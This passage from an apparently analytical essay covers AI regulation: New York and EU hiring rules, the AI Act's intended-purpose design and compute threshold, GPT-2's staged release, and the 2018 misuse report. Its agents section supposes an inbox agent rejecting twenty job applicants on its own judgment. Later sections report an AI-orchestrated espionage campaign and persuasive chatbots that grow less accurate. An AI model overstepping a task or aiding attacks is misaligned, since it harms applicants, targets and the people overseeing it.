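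The test resembles New York's question about which criterion weighs most, but the European judges put the duty on the company that makes the score, while New York exempts the vendor. Article 22 could also apply more widely because it refers to effects on a person and does not list forms of output. That makes it closer to a technology-neutral rule, one that specifies effects or functions without naming a technique. But this wording also left its scope uncertain, and the GDPR had applied for more than five years before the court confirmed that the rule covered credit scores, which had been an obvious candidate from the start.

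It is uncertain whether the ruling covers the recruiter's chat. The case concerned a probability value, not a written comparison of applicants, although a court could reason that both have the same effect on a rejected applicant. A harder problem is that SCHUFA's business was scoring people for banks, while the developer of a general-purpose model has not set out to assess anyone and does not know which of its millions of conversations will lead to an applicant's rejection. The employer is the natural party to hold responsible, but it may be unable to explain why the model preferred one applicant, which could reopen the gap that the court closed for credit scores.

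### When the user is the person affected

The rules in New York and Europe protect someone whom an institution is judging. Most people now meet AI in another way, by asking it for something themselves. A job seeker may use a chatbot to rewrite a résumé, prepare for an interview or decide what salary to ask for. If it advises women to ask for less than equally qualified men, the harm resembles the discrimination that New York wanted to prevent, but hardly any of the law's protections would help:

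- A notice that AI is involved tells the job seeker nothing new.
- The right to request another process is worthless, since anyone can close the chat window.
- There is no decision to appeal, because the job seeker chose the figure.
- An auditor can't calculate selection rates when nobody has been selected.

The job seeker needs sound advice, protection of what they typed, and a warning when the model is guessing. Only the developer or the company running the chatbot can provide these, and Local Law 144 places no duties on them. An auditor with access to the model could still test for bias without an employer's records, by sending the same question many times with only the name or sex changed and comparing the answers.

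People still use AI to judge others, however. When the recruiter types in the 60 applications, the recruiter is a user, but the applicants are being judged. Chat models have made judging people easier. A bank once had to buy or build a scoring system, which left contracts and technical documents for an inspector to find. Now a landlord with one flat to let can ask a chatbot to compare the applicants and leave no trace outside a private account. Rules that protect users can therefore add to the rules for scoring systems but not replace them.

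Purpose-built hiring software is also still in use. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described growing pressure from state regulators on employers that screen candidates with AI, and the EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Biased scoring, which critics warned about in the 2010s, has remained a problem through several generations of software.

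The impact ratio has held up better than the definition that determines when New York employers must calculate it. It needs only the number of people in each group who applied and the number who advanced, so it works equally well for a scoring program, a chat model or a human manager. If the city required the figures for every stage of hiring, whatever tools the employer used, nobody would have to argue about whether a summary is a simplified output. Employers would have to collect more data, and small firms' ratios would be too unstable to mean much. But the city would also learn how fairly people choose without software. As Wright and colleagues point out, no law requires employers to disclose that, so applicants who opt out of the software can't know whether the human alternative is any better.

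## The EU AI Act and the idea of an intended purpose

New York's council regulated one use of AI and put the duties on employers. On 21 April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single, much broader law covering most AI in the European Union. It put most of the duties on the companies that make the systems. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies", and the European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentioned a "single future-proof definition of AI".

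That definition held up fairly well. It listed "content" among an AI system's outputs two years before the OECD added the word to its own definition, which the final Act largely adopted. The trouble came from the definition of a system's intended purpose.

### Software as a product

The Commission modelled its proposal on product-safety law, in which the requirements for a product depend on its intended purpose. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates this with geotextiles, fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must follow one standard for fabric that will go under a road and another for fabric that will go into a dam. The paper also describes a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony bought for competitions, because it was two centimetres taller than advertised and therefore too tall to enter.

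The proposal defined a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider had in mind, including the setting and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Officials would look for the purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so how a provider described its system would largely determine which rules it had to follow.

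This suits a narrow system, such as software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Under the proposal, tests did not have to go "beyond what is necessary" to achieve the purpose. The purpose also determined how accurate the system had to be and how long the provider had to keep its logs.

### Four levels of risk

The Commission sorted AI systems by the risk of their use:

| Level | Examples from the proposal | Rule |
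|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; harmful subliminal manipulation; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
| High | Safety parts of regulated products; the uses listed in Annex III | Detailed duties before and after sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

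Annex III covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Boine and Rolnick divide these into 21 uses and judge that 18 of them involve helping to decide whether someone gets a service or can exercise a right. The list was therefore based on much the same idea of AI as in New York, software that helps an institution judge people.

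The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people could oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider had to check that it met the requirements, attach the CE mark found on toys and kettles, and in most cases enter it in an EU database. After the sale, the provider had to monitor the system and report serious incidents. Most providers of Annex III systems could check compliance themselves. The main exception was remote biometric identification, which needed an outside assessor.

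The Commission could add new uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight areas. It had planned for new uses of AI in hiring or policing, but it had no way to add a model that people could use in all eight areas and hundreds of others.

### A chat model and 200 CVs

Suppose the proposal had become law unchanged, and an employer in Lyon asked a general chat model to pick five people to interview from 200 CVs. Annex III covers recruitment, so software sold for screening applicants would be high-risk. Whether the chat model was also high-risk would depend on what its provider had written about it.

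If the provider described the model as an assistant for writing and answering questions, recruitment would not be its intended purpose. The provider would only have to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. The proposal did tell providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but that duty applied only to systems already classed as high-risk. The employer would probably avoid the high-risk duties too, because under the proposal someone who changed a system's purpose took on the provider's duties only if the system was already high-risk. The high-risk rules would then not protect the 200 applicants.

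If the provider's website showed the same model sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans, the model would be high-risk for each of those uses, because advertising counted as evidence of purpose. A provider that truthfully said its model could help with any professional task might, on a literal reading, have to prove it accurate and fair enough for all 21 high-risk uses, even if most customers used it to write emails.

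The two cases differ only in how the model is described. A sensible provider would therefore say as little as possible about what its model could do, although a safety law should encourage the opposite. The risk classes, the tests and the division of duties all depended on the assumption that AI systems were narrow.

### Where the picture came from

Boine and Rolnick trace this picture to the public debates of the late 2010s. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimated whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against Black people. The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed two years later. The company had targeted people with political messages based on personality traits inferred from their Facebook activity. Both systems used fairly simple statistics, and journalists and policymakers called them AI although their makers did not.

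The Commission set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020, which gave biased prediction of reoffending as one of its few concrete examples of harm. GPT-3 came out three months later, but the Commission kept the same approach. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices constrained later ones.

Boine and Rolnick think the scoring picture led to three mistaken beliefs: that risk depends only on where people use a system, that AI harms only individuals, and that the harm comes from flawed data. The first is the most serious mistake for general-purpose models, since a model that helps someone write malicious software is dangerous in any setting. The third criticism is a little unfair to the Commission, which also required human oversight and protection against attacks, as Boine and Rolnick partly acknowledge.

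### From an exemption to duties for models

The gap did not go unnoticed for long.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | The Future of Life Institute and others warn in a public consultation that the draft has no answer to general-purpose AI |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of member states, proposes an exemption for general-purpose systems |
| 2022 | France, the next chair, proposes separate rules for them |
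| Late 2022 | The Council agrees that their providers should have some duties |
| June 2023 | Parliament proposes a tiered regime for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on the final Act |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |

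The first official answer largely exempted developers. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian chair wrote that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose in the legal sense, and that selling or using one should not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who used such a system for a listed purpose would become its provider. So the employer in Lyon would have had to document and test a model it had not built and could not inspect, while the developer only had to "cooperate, as appropriate".

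Slovenia had identified the problem correctly but assigned the work to the party least able to do it. The Council's late 2022 position moved some duties back to developers. However, it exempted any developer that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, so a provider's own wording could still decide whether the rules applied.

The final Act added a separate layer of duties for the model itself, whatever anyone uses it for. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, summarises them:

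- **Every provider** of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give other developers the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.
- **Providers of free and open-source models** have only the copyright and summary duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk".
- **Providers of models with systemic risk**, open or closed, must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack.

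The details are in the Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft. More than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

Signing gives companies limited protection. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a provider has complied. As of that update, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

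### Did the law fail or adapt?

Boine and Rolnick compared the late additions to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole", because the rest of the text still depended on end uses. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, likewise called the proposal "a poor fit for foundation models" in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. It said the proposal reflected traditional product law, in which each product has a single, well-defined purpose.

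Uuk argues that the gap was known from August 2021 and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". He disputes the popular account that ChatGPT caught the negotiators by surprise and proved that regulators are always too late. Lawmakers went on to revise the draft, write rules for models, and set up an AI Office within the Commission that can keep refining those rules. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on the risks of advanced AI, and helped to shape these provisions, so he is partly defending his own work.

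Uuk is right about the dates. But he describes the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose AI "might need its own treatment" and leaves out that the treatment was an exemption. A warning made fifteen months before ChatGPT had led to a text that relieved developers of nearly all obligations. ChatGPT therefore seems to have mattered more than Uuk allows, at least to how strict the final rules were.

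Luck also helped, because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, so negotiators could add a chapter. If they had finished sooner, they would have needed an amending law. That might still have worked, since the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

The critics and Uuk are mostly judging different things. Boine and Rolnick, and Bruegel, wrote about drafts, before the December 2023 agreement. Bruegel recommended much of what followed. It wanted lighter duties for most foundation models and full duties only for "systemic" ones, which regulators might identify partly by the computing power used in training. Its criticism of the original design is still correct, because the negotiators kept the rules based on purpose and added rules for models.

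### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results, its number of users or the tools it can use. It can change the threshold without a new law.

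Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training text can estimate the number of operations. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. The total is therefore roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, this gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23. Here is the same calculation for two later models with downloadable weights:

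| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose this measure. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The number is also hard to dispute. The choice rests on the assumption that more computing produces a more capable model, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Bruegel wrote cautiously that such measures "presumably correlate somewhat" with a model's later importance.

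Reasoning models were the first serious problem for the threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, made by further training DeepSeek-V3 to reason at length before answering. This extra training was small compared with the first stage, so the total stayed well below 10^25 operations. R1 was nevertheless much better at mathematics than the largest Llama 3.1, which had used roughly ten times as much computing and was far above the threshold. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to think, and the Act doesn't count computing after release.

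**Distillation** means training a small model (the student) on the answers of a large one (the teacher). The student acquires some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, say that a model's training total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data. They don't mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

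Better methods also weaken the threshold, but more gradually. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, the requirement fell by a factor of about 23 in the three years since the December 2023 agreement. A developer could then match a 2023 model at the threshold with about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, only 40% more than GPT-3 needed.

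How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. The Act defines the relevant abilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If lawmakers want to supervise those models, a cheap model that matches one from 2023 is no concern, and the threshold should rise over time. But help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous because better models exist. For those risks, a small model can matter as much as a large one, and a higher threshold would miss more of the models that pose them.

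The threshold is still useful as an early warning, because the Commission can use it to learn which companies are training very large models before the public can use them. But it is a poor measure of danger, so the Commission will have to rely increasingly on its power to designate smaller models one by one. That requires staff, tests and a willingness to argue with developers, and the fixed threshold was supposed to reduce the need for all three.

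### Agents

AI agents create problems for both halves of the Act. An agent's abilities depend on its tools, its memory and how many copies work together, none of which changes the number of operations used to train its model. Agents also make intended purpose harder to establish. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to clear an inbox, and the agent finds thirty job applications and rejects the twenty it judges weakest. The provider sold the agent as an office assistant and the manager wanted a tidy inbox, so neither chose to use AI to screen applicants.

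The Act has no separate chapter on agents and covers them as AI systems, usually ones built on a general-purpose model. The developer of that model has the duties the Act sets for general-purpose models, and the agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions agents by name only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI products. It gives "agentic AI" as an example under the last code, which is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". But another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, and most agents are such systems, so it is unclear which code applies to them. The list affects only the organisations that apply to be assessors, and few agents need an outside assessor.

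### The CVs under the final Act

The final Act protects the applicants in Lyon better than the proposal did, at least on paper. An employer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Asking a chat model to choose whom to interview probably counts as such a change. Slovenia proposed a similar rule in 2021.

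The original provider then has to help. The Omnibus specifies that this means supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving the employer access for testing. A provider that refuses can be fined. But these duties don't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

One sentence in the terms of use can therefore release the developer from having to help the employer. The employer remains fully responsible for a model whose workings it can't see, and may not realise that it has become a provider. A large company would probably buy dedicated recruitment software instead, which is a good result. A restaurant owner with a chat subscription probably won't know that the rule exists. The new duties for models help only indirectly, because a developer can document and test its model thoroughly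 without checking how it ranks waiters.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

None of this applies to employers yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but companies were still waiting for the technical standards describing how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. Many national authorities were also late.

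The European Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026, but that a dispute over the list of regulated products delayed them. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

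The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The explanation of this exemption still treats AI systems much like physical products. Once a company has sold "at least one individual unit" of a system, it may go on selling other units of the same "type and model" under the old rules. This makes sense for lifts, but a hosted recruitment tool has no units, and its provider may update it every week, so companies and regulators will have to argue about which update amounts to a new design.

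Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Unlike most critics of the delay, she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, lawmakers only postponed the problem. People who want stricter rules could agree that the delay did not resolve questions about the Act's design.

The duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission left out of its 2021 proposal, have applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules at the centre of that proposal will start later, more than six and a half years after it was published.

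### Enforcement so far

The Commission's bans have applied since February 2025, but the duties for general-purpose models carried no penalties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to change models or withdraw them from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

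According to Uuk, the AI Office does this work with more than 125 staff, and 60 independent experts advise it and can alert it to systemic risks. The Omnibus also made the office the supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One authority can therefore examine both a chat service and the model behind it, which could have fallen to different regulators under the original division of work. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use them.

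### A ban based on what a system can do

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. Under the 2021 approach, a company could have said that its image generator was intended for art. That defence is no longer enough, because a provider breaks the new rule if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design, training or capabilities make them a foreseeable and repeatable result and it lacks adequate safeguards.

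The second test would have covered the chat model in Lyon if lawmakers had applied it to recruitment, because any competent language model can foreseeably be used to rank CVs, even if its provider doesn't advertise that use. But extending the test to all 21 uses would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, which is the other half of the original problem. The test works for intimate images because lawmakers want providers to block that output, whereas ranking job applicants is legal and only needs to be fair.

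The same amendments also moved in the opposite direction by narrowing the definition of a "safety component", a part that can make a machine or medical device high-risk. A part now qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. Lawmakers kept a second test, which covers parts whose failure would endanger people, so a manufacturer can't avoid the definition simply by calling its braking software a convenience feature.

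## The staged release of GPT-2 and the 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2019 OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. AI researchers normally shared such models freely, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and fraud. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. Withholding it would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

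Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, three of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, had helped write a report on the criminal and political misuse of AI a year earlier. The report suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and GPT-2 was the first well-known trial of that idea.

### Four models in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside it |
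|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting its text |

OpenAI began to call this a "staged release" only in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI aimed to study each model in use before releasing a larger one. Four research institutions helped, some with early access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

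Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how credible readers found news stories written by GPT-2. The model continued real *New York Times* articles from their opening paragraphs, and a person picked the most readable results. Readers found about 66% of the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. For the two larger models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real articles. In a second study without hand-picking, the three models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away.

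OpenAI treated the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model, but the full model's gain over the one released in May was more than four times as large. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a reason to stop, even as small gains add up to a large one.

OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts on a website, and that the detector correctly classified about 95% of both the machine-written and the human-written posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be false positives. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%, which would reduce the false positives to 990 or fewer.

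OpenAI monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, a few explicit plans and no working tools. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They could see far less of what states and skilled criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could produce consistent extremist propaganda after further training.

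By November other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 anyway, partly to complete its test of a staged release.

### The criticism in 2019 and the argument in 2025

Academic specialists in language processing mostly disliked the decision. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract attention. In a post that Packt Hub reproduced, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told the company that it was spreading fear and obstructing science. Without access to the model, other researchers could not check its results.

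The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The critics were right that OpenAI could not keep the technique to itself. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich, Connor Leahy, planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Calling GPT-2 nothing special was a worse judgment, because OpenAI extended the same approach to build GPT-3 and then ChatGPT.

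The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had since left the company, replied that "none of it" had rested on that expectation (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He thought OpenAI was setting up a standard under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify a delay.

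Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 support him. The reasons they give for the delay are fake news, impersonation and spam. The delay also did little harm, since researchers had smaller versions to work with and the full model followed within nine months. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* also argues that, when a technology is improving exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm will respond too late.

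### From downloads to a chat page

OpenAI's plan assumed that a few developers could control access by timing their releases, that the main danger was large volumes of false text, and that users would be technically skilled people who downloaded a model.

The assumption about users was true in 2019, but Solaiman and colleagues did not expect it to stay true. They wrote that easier tools would bring in more users, including less skilled attackers, and that someone would eventually offer a public interface for producing text at scale. By May 2019, anyone could try the smaller GPT-2 models on a website.

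The assumption about false text mattered more, because it determined what OpenAI measured. The researchers tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories and whether software could detect them. They noted that people were already using the model to complete code and answer medical questions, but listed these uses as benefits, with a warning about bias in medicine. Nobody tested what would happen to a person who followed the model's advice. GPT-2 was too unreliable for many people to try this, so the omission was reasonable, but it meant that people could learn little about chatbots from the staged release.

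In June 2020 OpenAI changed its approach and offered GPT-3 through a paid interface. The 2018 report had proposed much the same thing, which it called "central access licensing". Customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers, so the provider can set terms, limit the rate of use and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. OpenAI later reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, such as spam for dubious medical products. In November 2022 ChatGPT removed the need for programming skills to use such a model.

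Other developers published their models' weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to keep its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers for a time before releasing it in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta and then Chinese companies released powerful language models for anyone to download. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $20. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones.

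### Open weights as a policy question

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off people who misuse the model. But outside researchers can study an open model properly, and hospitals can use one without sending records to another company. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that people can adapt an open model to languages with little text. Some participants in the workshop behind the 2018 report thought that concentrating AI in a few organisations was the biggest danger.

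Governments have mostly left the choice to developers. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

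OpenAI's original argument for delay still makes sense in a modest form. If rivals are six months behind, withholding a model gains about six months. The delay helps only if people use the time, for example to repair software that the model could attack. Staged release can do little more than this, and it can't keep an ability out of circulation permanently.

Developers now normally weigh a model's release in advance, and the leading ones explain how they do this in their safety frameworks. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. Before that release, its researchers tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. In 2019, OpenAI had mainly compared different sizes of GPT-2 and observed how people used the smaller ones.

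### What the 2018 report predicted

The earlier report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and security organisations. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, or by early 2023. They warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so the scores below test their judgment about what was likely.

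| Area | Prediction | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Personalised fraud on a large scale, with imitated voices and faces | Correct |
| Digital | Automated hacking and discovery of software flaws | Correct, but mostly after 2023 |
| Physical | Attacks with cheap drones | Correct, mostly with human pilots |
| Physical | Autonomous swarms, and hijacked cars and robots as weapons | Largely unfulfilled |
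| Political | Realistic fake videos of politicians | Correct |
| Political | Propaganda tailored to each voter | Possible, but tailoring seems to add little |
| Political | Automated surveillance of dissent | Correct, and partly under way in 2018 |

The central argument was economic. Criminals usually have to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few. Suppose a convincing personal message takes €50 worth of a swindler's time, and one recipient in a hundred loses €2,000. The swindler gains an average of €20 per message, so the fraud loses money. If software cuts the cost to €1, the fraud becomes profitable, and people who were never worth the effort become targets. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to increase the number of attackers, the rate of attacks and the range of victims in this way.

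This argument has lasted because it does not depend on how the software works. The report's picture of AI was otherwise typical of its time. It described AI research as work on playing games, guiding vehicles and classifying images, and two of its main scenarios featured cleaning and security robots. The attackers it described mostly combined specialised tools. It did not describe one general assistant that could write a message, translate it and program the website behind it.

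### Cyberattacks and fraud

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) identified no publicly documented attack that used AI. It cited a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within 12 months. It also suggested that chatbots might "eventually" pass for another person on a video call. Clear public cases took longer than the respondents expected. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-made imitations of colleagues.

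*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) described an operation against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Because the attackers used a hosted model, Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts.

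Cyberattacks became far more common in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a rise from September that involved cheap open models and illicitly resold access to closed ones, so keeping a model on its developer's servers did not fully prevent misuse either. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

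The Japanese figures count breaches, and in many of them investigators only suspect that AI was used. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. A successful attack often leaves no sign of whether a person or a program carried it out. The British agency found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind. This closely fits the 2018 report's economic argument, but gives less support to its other prediction, that AI would introduce new kinds of attack.

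Defenders use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how a model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone deployed it.

### Drones

Brundage and colleagues expected attacks with robots to become cheap while defences stayed expensive. This has happened with drones in the war in Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukrainian officials said that each drone had its own human operator and that some could switch to AI if the signal failed.

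The report acknowledged that the threat from drones existed "independently of AI", and cheap hardware has so far contributed more to that threat than machine judgment has. Its scenario of a cleaning robot that recognises a finance minister and explodes has not happened. Like the European Parliament in 2017, the report overestimated how soon robots would become so capable.

### Elections

The 2018 report warned about foreign governments, automated accounts and anonymous forgers, but fake videos of politicians often came from political groups, which it had barely considered. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated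 groups. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others showed opponents saying things they had never said. Fortune reported that more than 70% of the 220 videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October did not disclose the use of AI.

Experiments with chatbots are better evidence of persuasion than spending figures. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a real election with a model that argued for one candidate. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than political advertisements usually have. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. But the participants had agreed to take part, and most voters never discuss an election with a campaign's chatbot.

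According to the 2018 report, such persuasion would be powerful because messages would be tailored to each person. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested this with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and found that personalisation made little difference. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

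Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of the answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or out of date, according to NPR. Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded accidents, so these errors were outside their report's scope and don't count as a failed prediction.

The 2018 report's treatment of "deepfakes" is harder to excuse. It noted that people were already putting others' faces into pornographic videos, but discussed this as an early sign that the public would stop trusting video evidence. That passage did not mention the harm to the people whose faces were used. The EU did not ban systems for making such images until 2026.

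### Jack Clark's second thoughts

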